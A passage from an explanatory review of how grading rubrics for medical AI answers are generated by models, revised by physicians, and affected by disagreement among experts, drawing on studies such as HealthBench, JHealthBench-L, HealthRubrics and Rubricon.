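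A test based on one guideline covers only one disease. Chen, Maiga and colleagues instead used a system that searches for evidence on each question as it arrives. It searches a fixed list of sources, including public health agencies, the British guideline body NICE, drug references, the websites of large hospitals, and PubMed, an index of medical research. Llama-3.3-70B performs every step after the search. The invented example below follows one fact through the system. A man writes that his mother has diabetes and failing kidneys and asks whether she should double her metformin, a common diabetes drug.

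| Step | What happens to the fact |
|---|---|
| Guideline sentence | Stop metformin if the eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. |
| Search | The model writes three to five search queries, one of them about metformin and kidney disease on the NICE website. |
| Evidence summary | The model copies the key sentence with its source and notes the safety warning. |
| Single facts | "Patients with an eGFR below 30 must not take metformin" joins a list of prohibitions. |
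| Relevance filter | The fact stays, because the instructions protect all prohibitions and urgent warnings. |
| The user's needs | The model notes that the mother's latest eGFR is missing and that her son is probably not a clinician. |
| First rubric | +10: States that she must not take metformin if her eGFR is below 30. −10: Recommends doubling the dose without asking about kidney function. |
| Audit | The model notices that no criterion covers the missing result and adds +8: Asks for her latest eGFR. |

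An early error can remain in the final rubric because the audit compares the rubric with the list of facts and the notes on the user's needs, but not with the original page. If the model copies the threshold as 45, or if the page predates a change in the guidance, the audit won't catch the wrong number. The list of approved sources keeps out unreliable websites, but an approved page may still be outdated or not apply to this patient.

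The finished rubrics covered 50.20% of the physicians' requirements for the 254 HealthBench conversations, compared with 40.84% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote in one step. The same Llama model covered only 6.28% when it worked in one step, so most of its improvement must come from the procedure. The lead over GPT-4o is less certain because it depends on which model judges the coverage. It was 9.4 percentage points with GPT-4.1, 11.1 with gpt-oss-120b and 7.1 with Llama. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese test based on clinical records, the system scored 31.90%, compared with 28.75% for GPT-4o.

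The extra coverage did not come from simply writing more criteria. About 29% of the requirements in the system's rubrics also appeared in the physicians' rubrics, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. Adding irrelevant criteria would have lowered this percentage.

Chen, Maiga and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. Coverage on HealthBench fell by 14.6 points without the step that works out the user's needs, but by only 0.4 points without the step that breaks the evidence into single facts. This complicates the argument that generated rubrics are good because they rest on evidence. Much of the improvement came from considering who was asking and what information was missing, although the model also had the evidence summary at that step. The list of facts still makes a criterion easier to trace to its source.

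The published rubric for another question has some weaknesses. A 74-year-old with mild heart trouble asks how many more years they can expect to live. The rubric sensibly gives 10 points for mentioning warning signs such as chest pain and asking whether the patient has them. But it also gives 5 points for acknowledging that cardiovascular disease is a major cause of death and disability, which is of little use to this patient. The model may have taken this from the introduction to a public health page and made it a requirement. The rubric also scores some behavior twice, giving 8 points for asking about the patient's condition and subtracting 4 for failing to ask clarifying questions.

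In another experiment, Chen, Maiga and colleagues used the rubrics to improve answers. One model compared an answer with a rubric and listed edits, and a smaller model made them. A separate grader then scored the answers on the physicians' HealthBench criteria. Scores rose by 9.2 points with the system's rubrics, 6.7 with GPT-4o's, and 5.5 when the model criticised the answer without a rubric, which suggests that generated rubrics can guide useful corrections. The physicians' own rubrics raised scores by 15.2 points, but they had an advantage because the grader used the same criteria. The experiment therefore cannot show how far generated rubrics fall short of expert ones.

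### Better and worse answers

Other methods derive criteria from the differences between two answers to the same question. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model receives a question with one preferred and one rejected answer and writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules capture explicit demands in the question, such as a word limit. Principles describe less obvious qualities that made the preferred answer better. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model first summarises each answer, and another model then writes a short list of criteria to explain the preference. A consistency check then removes unsuitable rubrics. In both projects, the remaining rubrics become training data for a model that writes rubrics for new questions.

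Comparing answers focuses the criteria on mistakes that models actually make. It can also identify qualities that a guideline would not mention, such as a clear order of steps. But the comparison adds no medical knowledge beyond what the two answers contain, so it cannot reveal a drug warning that both omit. The instructions in *QUBRIC* also treat content that appears in both answers as probably essential. Two answers with the same outdated dose could therefore produce a critical criterion that requires that dose.

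*RubricHub* tries to reduce such errors by combining criteria from several models. Each model drafts criteria from general principles and sample answers, and the system merges the drafts because one model's criteria tend to reflect a single perspective. A last stage adds harder criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones. Merging can supply criteria that one model missed, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the models learned.

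The newest method, from October 2026, also tests whether each criterion favours better answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, begin with sample answers to each question, five from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. A generator writes five draft rubrics, and a grader applies them to the samples. The value of a criterion $c$ is the difference between the shares of strong and weak answers that meet it:

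$$e(c) = p_{\text{strong}}(c) - p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak answers meet a criterion, its value is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A criterion that every answer meets has a value of zero, because it cannot separate strong answers from weak ones. The system keeps the draft rubric with the highest average value. To fill gaps, it adds useful criteria from the other drafts and checks that the rubric covers each explicit request in the question.

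The next two checks look for mistakes that are hard to anticipate. In one, the model writes a deliberately poor answer that the rubric might fail to penalise. In the other, it writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a separate reviewer that sees the question and answer but not the rubric lists what is wrong or missing. The model then turns the relevant findings into new criteria. Finally, the system removes criteria that an evasive answer could meet and those with a value below −0.10, which weak answers meet noticeably more often than strong ones.

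That last rule assumes that the stronger model gives better answers on each point. Suppose that a newer model gives more accurate medical information than an older one but asks patients fewer questions. A criterion that rewards asking about allergies would then have a negative value, and the system would delete it even though it exposes a real fault in the newer model. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which refines rubrics by comparing artificial pairs of answers, has a related limitation, because the comparing model may misjudge answers whose quality it cannot verify. The paper's example is complex code, but a difficult diagnosis could present the same problem.

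Tkachenko and colleagues, of the company Handshake AI, tested their method on HealthBench and three other collections with expert-written rubrics, including professional tasks. They ranked answers from many models with the generated and the expert rubrics, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Agreement was 9% higher than with the best competing method. But the test treats the ranking from the expert rubrics as correct, so a generated rubric that improved on the experts' would score lower wherever the rankings differed.

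Many of the generators in these studies are old. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B date from 2024, and o3-mini and Qwen3-4B from 2025. Supporters can reasonably expect newer models to have more medical knowledge and follow long instructions more reliably. *Rubricon* works with any language model, so a developer can switch to a newer one without retraining it. The same is true of simpler methods such as RubricRAG, which gives the generator rubrics from similar questions as examples. But a newer generator will still reproduce a wrong dose if its instructions and sources present that dose as correct.

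## The case for models drafting and experts revising

A physician reading a model's rubric may spot an outdated dose in seconds. Writing the same rubric from scratch would take her much longer, and she would spend much of that time on criteria that a model can also list, such as common warning signs. Supporters of revision therefore have the model draft the criteria and the expert decide which are wrong or irrelevant to the patient, what is missing, and how many points each criterion deserves.

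Working from a single draft can also keep a rubric consistent. Each case in *JHealthBench-L* has about 13 interdependent criteria, and its developers decided against pooling criteria from several physicians because of the cost and the risk of contradictions. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a project in which experts corrected model-written rubrics once, before grading began. People agreed more with one another when they shared these rubrics, although a shared rubric might have had this effect whoever wrote it.

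Some developers turned to experts after trying generated criteria alone. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a medical language model, reports that generated rubrics were too similar from case to case and sometimes missed core points. The developers then had medical experts define what to assess, select suitable criteria from a model's list and give each between −10 and 10 points. Even Tkachenko and colleagues, whose method generates and tests criteria automatically, recommend that experts always review the result. They expect this to be much faster than writing rubrics by hand, but say it is still unclear how best to divide the work between people and models.

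### HealthRubrics

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this division of labour to 7,034 medical questions. They began with 103,575 questions that people had put to chatbots, each with competing answers, and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the medical ones. Three physicians then chose the better answer in each pair, unanimously for 55.2% of the pairs and by majority for the rest. Their choices matched the original users' only 60% to 64% of the time.

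GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' preference, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked wrong or ambiguous criteria and pointed out missing ones. A second physician checked the changes, and if either physician did not approve, the rubric went through another round. Reviewers settled 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 9.3% in the third. GPT-5.1 then put the approved content into a standard format. The 111 reviewers included attending and chief physicians from many specialties, most commonly surgery and internal medicine.

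Lyu and colleagues do not report how many criteria the physicians deleted, reworded or added, but the working time gives a rough idea. The physicians spent 632 hours in total, which may include time spent choosing the better answers. That is about 5.4 minutes per question, shared between at least two people. A physician could correct several criteria in that time, but would struggle to work out independently what a good answer should contain.

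The researchers tested whether the revision mattered by training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning with different sets of rubrics. Qwen3-32B graded its answers during training. The table shows the results as percentages. "Hard" is HealthBench's selection of difficult conversations, and the last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, the Chinese test based on clinical records.

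| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, Hard | HealthBench, all | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from reusable principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| The same method with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

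Training on unrevised drafts raised the score on the Hard selection by 16.0 points, compared with 17.7 points when physicians revised the drafts. Revision made more difference on HealthBench as a whole, where it increased the gain from 6.3 to 10.4 points, and on medical reasoning, where the drafts alone brought no improvement. But on safety and ethics, the model trained on unrevised drafts scored 3.6 points higher than the one trained on revised drafts. This fits poorly with the researchers' explanation that physicians' edits made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. The researchers give one score per version without a margin of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

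The drafts also contained some expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer the physicians preferred. The comparison therefore measures only what revision added beyond that preference. A model given only the question might have written worse drafts and left the physicians more to correct.

### Reusing what experts have decided

Even short reviews become expensive when a model is trained on tens of thousands of questions, so Lyu and colleagues condensed the revised rubrics into 119 reusable principles. They classified each rubric by how urgent the situation was, how much information was missing, whether the user was a professional, and which of 21 tasks the user wanted done. Software grouped similar criteria within each category, GPT-5.1 summarised the groups, and physicians edited the summaries until they agreed. For example, one principle for situations in which an emergency cannot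 be ruled out calls for calm language, next steps in order, and a clear statement of when to seek emergency care.

For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the categories, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into specific criteria. On the original 7,034 questions, this worked about as well as having physicians revise every rubric. Adding 16,872 questions improved the results further. In another experiment, which kept the amount of computation fixed, scores on the Hard selection rose with each increase in the number of questions from 1,000 to 20,000. A developer with few physician hours may therefore gain more if physicians refine principles instead of revising thousands of rubrics. But a principle does not contain the right dose for a particular patient, so the model must supply such details or leave them out.

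Lyu and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on the full set of questions, and its score on the Hard selection rose from 15.0% to 33.4%. It scored higher than OpenAI's o3 (31.6%) and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (15.1%), but lower than Baichuan-M2-32B (34.7%), whose developers had also used criteria that experts selected and weighted. All these models date from 2025, so the comparison indicates how much rubrics can improve a fairly small model, but not how that model would compare with the best models of late 2026.

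*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) also reused expert judgement, but started from rubrics that physicians had already written for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as turning a patient's account into a clinical note. Software grouped criteria with a similar purpose. Domain experts then corrected the groups, removed outliers and settled on 29 general criteria. One prohibits inventing clinical information that the user did not report.

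For each prompt, a language model rates the relevance of every criterion from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score above a fixed threshold, which leaves between 11 and 12 criteria on average. For example, a criterion about the layout of a clinical note should apply when a user requests such a note, but not when they ask for a diagnosis. In training, an answer gains one point for each positive criterion it meets and loses one for each negative criterion it meets. The reward is the total divided by the number of selected criteria.

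The results depended heavily on the selection step. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 out of 1 on held-out data tasks after training with the selected criteria, but only 0.051 after training with all 29 criteria. Training with a single general instruction gave 0.278, and training with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt gave 0.321. All final scores were based on the physicians' own criteria, so a model could not score well merely by satisfying the criteria used in training. But the lead over GPT-4.1's criteria is small, and the whole set of data tasks contains only 477 conversations.

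Making criteria general removes some of the knowledge that experts put into them. One of the 29 criteria requires the answer to recommend a combination therapy, which may have been right for certain patients but would be wrong for someone who needs a single drug. Another requires "the correct differential diagnoses" (the plausible explanations for the symptoms) without naming them. The grader then has to know the diagnoses, whereas a physician writing a criterion for one conversation could list them. The relevance check can exclude criteria that do not suit a prompt, but it cannot restore these details.

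### What a reviewer may not notice

A reviewer can spot a wrong dose in a draft more easily than she can notice that a question about pregnancy is missing. She may also check that each item is reasonable without asking whether the whole list covers what matters. *JHealthBench-L* calls this risk *anchoring*, meaning that the reviewer stays too close to the draft.

The format of a draft can limit revision too. HealthRubrics instructed GPT-5.1 to write positively worded criteria without points. A physician could request another check, but the format had no way to penalize dangerous advice heavily. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of medical consultations over several messages, three experts vote on whether to keep each generated criterion and may suggest changes to it. Criteria with fewer than two votes are deleted. This can remove bad criteria efficiently, but the experts don't vote on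 important points that the model never listed.

To test directly for anchoring, researchers could give some physicians a draft and others a blank page for the same cases, then compare the rubrics. No one appears to have run this experiment for grading criteria. The closest evidence comes from hospitals where language models draft replies to patients' messages.

In an observational hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. When physicians used more than a tenth of a draft, they kept about 86% of it. They also wrote faster than when they started from scratch, but they spent longer reading, so their total inbox time hardly changed. Keeping so much of a draft could be risky if it omits something important. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) found, for example, that models had trouble matching clinicians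 at asking patients for further information. But the physicians in the hospital study chose which drafts to use, so they may have kept most of the text because those drafts were good.

Other hospital evidence suggests that clinicians review drafts critically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. This weakens the claim that experts simply approve what they see, but it does not show that they notice omissions. A physician replying to her own patient may also have more reason to be careful than someone reviewing their hundredth rubric of the week.

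One safeguard developers have tried is blind review. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians who had not worked on a case reviewed its criteria without knowing whether each came from a plain translation, the model's draft or a specialist's rewrite. At least one of them flagged 14.1% of the plain translations, 5.0% of the model's drafts and 6.7% of the rewrites (3 of 45). Hiding the origin prevents reviewers from trusting or distrusting a criterion because a model wrote it. But they still start from a finished list and may overlook the same gaps the specialist did.

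Having experts work before the model does addresses the problem more directly. Zhao and colleagues collected rubrics that oncology fellows wrote before a model merged them, so no draft rubric could influence the fellows. The experts for *Baichuan-M2* defined what to assess before the model proposed criteria. Either approach takes more expert time than correcting a draft, but it gives the expert a chance to think of something the model would not have listed.

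In HealthRubrics, physicians noticed a gap in GPT-5.1's proposed list of tasks. They added a category for guidance before and after operations and other procedures. Patients often asked about this, but the model's early groupings had given it little attention. A missing category in a list of about twenty is probably easier to notice than a missing criterion in one of 7,034 rubrics.

### Evidence that revision was substantive

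When a paper says that physicians reviewed the criteria, the claim is hard for readers to judge without a record of what the physicians changed. Readers need to know what share of the criteria the physicians deleted, how many they edited for medical content or points, and how many they only reworded. Added criteria are the clearest sign that an expert looked beyond the draft.

These shares also depend on what the model knew when it wrote the draft. In *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), physicians curated rubrics for individual hospital cases, and the model that wrote those rubrics could see what later happened to each patient. If physicians add few criteria to such a draft, it may have been nearly complete, or it may have anchored their judgment.

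The specialists who worked on *JHealthBench-L* accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of 1,030 criteria, went back to the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4%. The low rate of rewriting is less surprising here because the model was adapting criteria that physicians had already written for HealthBench. The developers also released the text from each stage with the physicians' reasons, so others can check whether a change affected the medical content or only the wording.

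Physicians revised more heavily in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a test of medical values, although they reviewed case descriptions rather than criteria. They edited 24 of the 50 cases in the final set and changed at least 42% of the words in half of those 24, which is hard to explain as proofreading. A second physician then approved or rejected each case without knowing what the first had changed.

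Light editing is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the draft was good or that the reviewer was inattentive. Developers could tell which by removing an important criterion from some drafts and adding a wrong one to others. If reviewers caught most of the wrong criteria but restored few of the missing ones, it would make sense to have experts write down their own main points before they see the draft.

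## How much experts disagree about criteria

Two physicians may score the same answer differently because they put different criteria in the rubric, give the same criterion different points, or disagree about whether the answer meets it. Suppose two physicians each write a rubric for answers to the parent of the feverish three-year-old. Only one includes a criterion about how much the child is drinking. Both want the answer to list signs that call for urgent care, but one gives this 8 points and the other 3. If the answer only tells the parent to see a doctor should the child get worse, one physician may accept this as a warning sign while the other does not.

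A paper that reports high or low agreement among experts may have measured any of these. Most of the evidence concerns grading, because a single exercise can produce thousands of yes-or-no decisions. To compare rubrics, researchers must pay at least two experts to each write a rubric for the same case.

### Whether an answer meets a criterion

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made for HealthBench, using the 34 consensus criteria. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation, an answer and one criterion, then marked whether the answer met the criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same combination, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than they would by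 chance, but not by a wide margin.

The study also found that differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in these marks, so knowing who graded an answer does little to help predict its mark. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8% comes from the particular answer, how a particular physician judged it against a particular criterion, and chance. For example, two equally strict physicians may still disagree over whether an answer included enough questions for the patient.

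The 81.8% includes disagreement among physicians, but also cases in which one answer plainly met a criterion and another plainly did not, because the calculation has no separate term for the answer. In a second calculation, which addressed disagreement directly, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in which combinations physicians disputed. Neither the wording of the criteria nor the medical specialty explained much. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone would do little to reduce disagreement. This may be too broad, because several physicians had already agreed on all 34 criteria. The choice of criterion might have mattered more in a set that included badly written ones.

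Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of combinations when the conversation contained no uncertainty, and on 28.0% when it lacked important context or was ambiguously phrased. The odds of disagreement (the number of disputed combinations for each undisputed one) were about 0.15 and 0.39, an odds ratio of 2.55. When the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that the evidence does not settle the question, graders disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01).

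Real medical uncertainty does not divide physicians, possibly because they can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty even if they would treat the patient differently. The consensus criteria are general enough to recur across conversations, so graders seldom have to choose between treatments. A physician writing criteria for one patient often has to make that choice, and medical uncertainty could matter much more for those criteria. Even missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

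Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same combination twice, so the data cannot show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slide of borderline tissue a second time repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Disagreement among physicians also limits how well an AI grader can do. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, had a *macro F1* of 0.709 against the physicians' marks. This measure averages how well a grader identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would match them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation, so GPT-4.1 agreed with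 them about as well as they agreed among themselves. This agreement does not show that its verdicts are correct, since there may be no settled verdict to compare them with.

Two other projects used criteria written for individual cases and found similar or slightly better agreement. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade the same answers by 11 models. The grading produced 82,500 pairs of decisions, and macro F1 between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model wrote the answers. Many disagreements involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should go to hospital.

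For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 grading decisions. Each rubric combines many decisions, so these differences can add up. The two physicians' scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. They were reviewing the rubric during the same session, which may have affected their grading. After the team settled the disputed decisions, the best AI grader agreed with the final verdicts more closely than the two physicians had agreed with each other.

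None of these figures measures disagreement over what the criteria should be. In the HealthBench data, physicians could only mark finished criteria as met or not met. They could not add or remove criteria or change their points. A physician might correctly mark a criterion as met even if she would never have put it in the rubric.

### Which criteria belong in the rubric

The most direct way to study disagreement about criteria is to have experts write rubrics separately for the same case. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 cases, with two clinicians working separately on each case. The rubrics were for judging notes that an AI system had written from recordings of consultations. The clinicians' rubrics contain 1 to 15 criteria, with a median of 5. The paper attributes differences between experts to the norms of their specialties, their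 tolerance of risk and their views on what documentation is for.

The study compared the two clinicians' rubrics by how they ranked the same notes, and the rankings agreed only moderately. The rankings cannot show whether the clinicians chose different criteria or gave the same criteria different points. The rubrics were also not entirely independent, because each had to include a criterion on completeness and another on not repeating what was already in the patient's chart. Clinicians could start from a blank page or from a rubric already filled in from the case, and a shared starting point would make two rubrics more alike.

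Clinicians sometimes had trouble expressing even their own judgement in a rubric. A rubric entered the study only if an AI grader using it scored the note its author considered best above the one the author considered worst in all three rounds of grading. Of the project's 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. A rubric may have failed because its author left out what made the better note better, or because the AI grader made a mistake.

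Physicians' replies to 285 of Zheng and colleagues' cases provide indirect evidence of disagreement. On average, the replies met only about 10 of the 30 criteria, so the physicians evidently did not think to include most of what their colleagues had listed, or did not consider it worth including. This gap probably exaggerates the disagreement, because busy doctors write briefly and may leave out points they would readily accept in a rubric. Most of the physicians in this part of the project were also residents, who are still in training.

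Experts seem to accept most criteria that others have written. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria for *JHealthBench-L*, and *PRBench* (2025), a test in law and finance, reports a similar 93.9% when an independent expert checked finished criteria. Two experts might still write different rubrics, because an expert can approve a reasonable criterion that they would not have thought of or chosen to include. When two physicians rated how much each translated rubric needed to change for Japan (not at all, slightly or substantially), they gave the same rating for only 43 of 80 rubrics.

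Together, the results suggest that experts' criteria differ more because experts overlook things than because they disagree about them. One physician lists criteria that another did not consider, and the other would accept many of them if asked. No single study has tested, on the same cases, both whether experts omit each other's criteria and whether they would accept them.

Experts may also approach the same job differently. Nagar and colleagues asked specialists in obesity and in spinal conditions to edit rubrics drafted by a model. Both groups moved criteria on clinical content to the top. The spine specialists were willing to rewrite criteria they considered wrong for the patient, while the obesity specialists mostly kept the model's text and recorded whether they approved of it. Nagar and colleagues interpret this as a difference between specialties, but the two groups also dealt with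 different kinds of patients.

Location can matter as much as specialty. The rubric for a HealthBench conversation in Brazilian Portuguese about sudden chest pain gives 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. The *JHealthBench-L* team translated the conversation into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 models. None met the criterion when it was translated but still required a Brazilian number, and 48 met it when it named the Japanese number, 119. Physicians in the two countries would agree on the medicine, but each would consider the other's criterion wrong for their own patients.

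### How many points a criterion deserves

Doctors can agree that an answer contains a serious error but disagree about how many points to deduct, and a smaller deduction can let that answer score as well as one without the error. The invented rubric for the feverish child deducted 9 points for recommending aspirin, and Answer B, which recommended it, scored 0.55. If another doctor agreed that aspirin was wrong but deducted only 4 points, Answer B would score 0.80, the same as Answer A, which did not recommend aspirin.

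Experts agree more easily on how to classify an item than on how much it matters. In *TN-Eval* (2025), a project on grading therapists' notes, five therapists agreed completely on which section of a note each item belonged to. Their agreement on the items' relative importance was good but incomplete, with a Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters) of 0.68. That figure may overstate their agreement, since one therapist assigned the importance levels first and the other four checked them. The oncology fellows who wrote separate rubrics for *PanCanBench* sometimes differed much more.

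Revised rubrics provide little evidence of how much experts disagree about criteria. The physicians working on *JHealthBench-L* changed the points for only 14 of about a thousand criteria, but they started with the points that HealthBench's physicians had already assigned. The software in Nagar and colleagues' study did not let specialists change points.

The choice of points may also influence the grading. HealthBench's AI grader sees the points beside each criterion, including whether they are positive or negative. When *JHealthBench-L* regraded identical answers, the grader changed its verdict on 51.8% of the criteria with new points, compared with 7.3% of unchanged criteria. Only a few criteria had new points, and some of those also had new wording, so the points may not be the only cause.

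### A rubric that contradicted itself

One of HealthBench's conversations shows what can happen when developers combine several physicians' criteria without settling their differences. A breastfeeding mother with postpartum depression takes 50 mg of sertraline, an antidepressant. She asks when to take it to feel less groggy and what else might help her keep going. The table shortens five of the rubric's 21 criteria and applies them to two invented answers. Answer A tells her to skip a dose when the tiredness builds up and to drink more coffee. Answer B tells her never to change when she takes the medicine without seeing her provider first.

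| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends skipping, splitting or otherwise rescheduling doses without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first | −10 | met | not met |
| Suggests splitting or skipping a dose if fatigue is building up | +7 | met | not met |
| Recommends more caffeine while breastfeeding | −9 | met | not met |
| Suggests caffeine to counteract drowsiness | +5 | met | not met |
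| Suggests that changes to the schedule always require seeing a provider first | −8 | not met | met |
| **Total from these criteria** | | **−7** | **−8** |

The cautious answer scores lower than the one that tells a depressed patient to skip her medicine. Each criterion makes some sense on its own, but combining them in one rubric causes the problem. For example, moving a daily pill from morning to evening may not need an appointment, which could explain the penalty for insisting on one.

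According to *JHealthBench-L*, the language model that drafted the Japanese version flagged the conflict for human review, but the specialist who first worked on the case adopted the draft anyway. Two other physicians then reviewed the rubric independently, and each addressed a different contradiction. One wanted to turn the +7 criterion into a penalty, because stopping an antidepressant without supervision can cause withdrawal symptoms and relapse. The other limited the caffeine penalty to more than an appropriate amount.

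In the final review, a group led by physicians set the criterion on splitting or skipping doses to −10. The specialist rewrote the caffeine criterion to add a limit, explaining that about 200 to 300 mg a day, or two to three cups, has little effect on breast milk. The reviewers resolved the conflict over doses by choosing a side, and the one over caffeine by finding a quantity that made both physicians partly right. They did not delete any criteria, and two now deduct 10 points each for overlapping advice about doses. Unless their wording prevents both from applying, a response could lose 20 points for a single bad suggestion.

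Conflicts like this can come from mistakes rather than differences of opinion. Another HealthBench rubric, for someone with a patient in severe chest pain, deducted 8 points for explaining what to do until the emergency services arrive, including following the dispatcher's instructions. The reviewers treated the deduction as a mistake and changed it to +8. Counting every contradiction in a merged rubric as disagreement will therefore overstate how much physicians differ.

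### Ways to resolve disagreement

**Keeping only what experts agree on** avoids contradictions, but it can remove the most important criteria. If one physician rewards advice to skip a dose and another penalises it, the rubric loses both criteria and no longer covers that potentially dangerous advice. The remaining criteria tend to be general. Zheng and colleagues compiled 73 consensus criteria, which include answering the user's main question early and adding follow-up advice to a treatment plan. They gave the list to physicians as a reference for writing specific criteria and did not use it as a rubric.

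*MedDialogRubrics* used a majority vote, which is less strict, but a vote to delete does not show whether the expert considered the criterion false, trivial or repetitive. *ConRub-Med* (2026) had two medical experts judge separately whether each of 272 generated criteria was medically valid, was clinically relevant, contained a single requirement, and added anything to the others. With those answers, a developer could delete a false criterion but keep a minor one and give it fewer points.

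**Adjudication**, in which another expert decides, produces a complete rubric and can correct plain mistakes. It worked reasonably well for the mother taking sertraline. But when both physicians have a defensible view, the adjudicator's preference becomes the standard, and a different adjudicator might have chosen the other view. Readers also can't tell from the final rubric that the physicians disagreed, unless a record of the dispute is published, as *JHealthBench-L* did.

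Experts can also negotiate. *Development of a checklist for evaluating psychiatric reports* used a Delphi process, in which participants give their opinions over several rounds and receive feedback in between. Clinicians divided up to 50 points among the items, and the team discussed the results until it reached a consensus. This works well when experts differ in degree, such as 3 points versus 8, but badly when they disagree about whether something is good or bad. Averaging +7 and −10, for example, gives −1.5, which would treat skipping an antidepressant as a minor fault, a view neither physician held.

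**Keeping several rubrics** preserves the disagreement. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* scored every note with both clinicians' rubrics, which shows whether a system does well by both or only one. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, takes a related approach by using physicians' level of agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. A model has to give the right level of urgency on clear cases, while on ambiguous ones the test can assess whether the model's answers reflect the physicians' uncertainty.

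Writing more than one rubric takes at least twice as much expert time, and the result is harder to use. Training a model requires one score for each answer, so somebody has to decide how to combine the rubrics. Two rubrics are also too few to distinguish a respectable minority opinion from an error, since any disagreement is an even split. The HealthBench data have the same limitation, because exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the combinations and most disputes were therefore ties.

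**Deferring to guidelines** replaces personal opinion with a published source that others can check. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a critique of HealthBench suggesting that relying on expert opinion instead of guidelines may increase disagreement. A guideline could probably have settled the question of caffeine and breastfeeding, but it is less likely to cover how a groggy mother should organise her day.

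Guidelines also disagree with one another. The *JHealthBench-L* team, for instance, had to replace American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. One of Zheng and colleagues' general criteria deals with such conflicts by ranking Chinese guidelines first, East Asian ones second, and those written for all populations last. This rule gives consistent results, but it favours the local guideline even when a foreign one rests on newer or better evidence. Deferring to guidelines also means losing the expert's judgement of when to depart from them.

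### Judging a generated rubric against one expert's

These disagreements complicate the usual test of a generated rubric, which is to count how many of an expert's criteria it contains. The retrieval system that Chen, Maiga and colleagues built covered 50.20% of the requirements in HealthBench's rubrics. The system missed a great deal if a second physician working alone would have covered 80%, but it did as well as a colleague if she would have covered only 50%. In that case, its omissions should count as errors only if hers do too.

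Sometimes a perfect match isn't possible. A sensible rubric for the mother taking sertraline could not both reward and penalise the suggestion to skip a dose, so a generated rubric that did either would be marked as missing a criterion from the original. Extra criteria in a generated rubric are also hard to interpret, because the expert may have rejected the point, forgotten it, or thought it too minor to include. The high approval rates for finished criteria suggest that the expert would accept many of the extra ones, but most of the finished criteria had already passed a check by an expert.

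A fairer test would have several experts write rubrics separately for each case, then count how often each expert's criteria appear in the others' rubrics and in the model's. The experts could then review the criteria they had not written, without knowing the source. If a physician approves a criterion she left out, she probably overlooked it or thought it minor, but if she rejects it, she and its author disagree. A criterion the model omitted would be much stronger evidence of a gap if most of the experts wrote it than if only one did.

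Even though experts disagree about criteria, some differences between rubrics are mistakes. A generated criterion that rewards a lethal dose is wrong whether or not any physician's rubric mentions the drug, and a reviewer can show this from the evidence without counting how many criteria match. Likewise, a rubric should include a warning if leaving it out could kill the patient, even if only one physician in five thought to write it down.

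## What model-generated criteria miss and what they add

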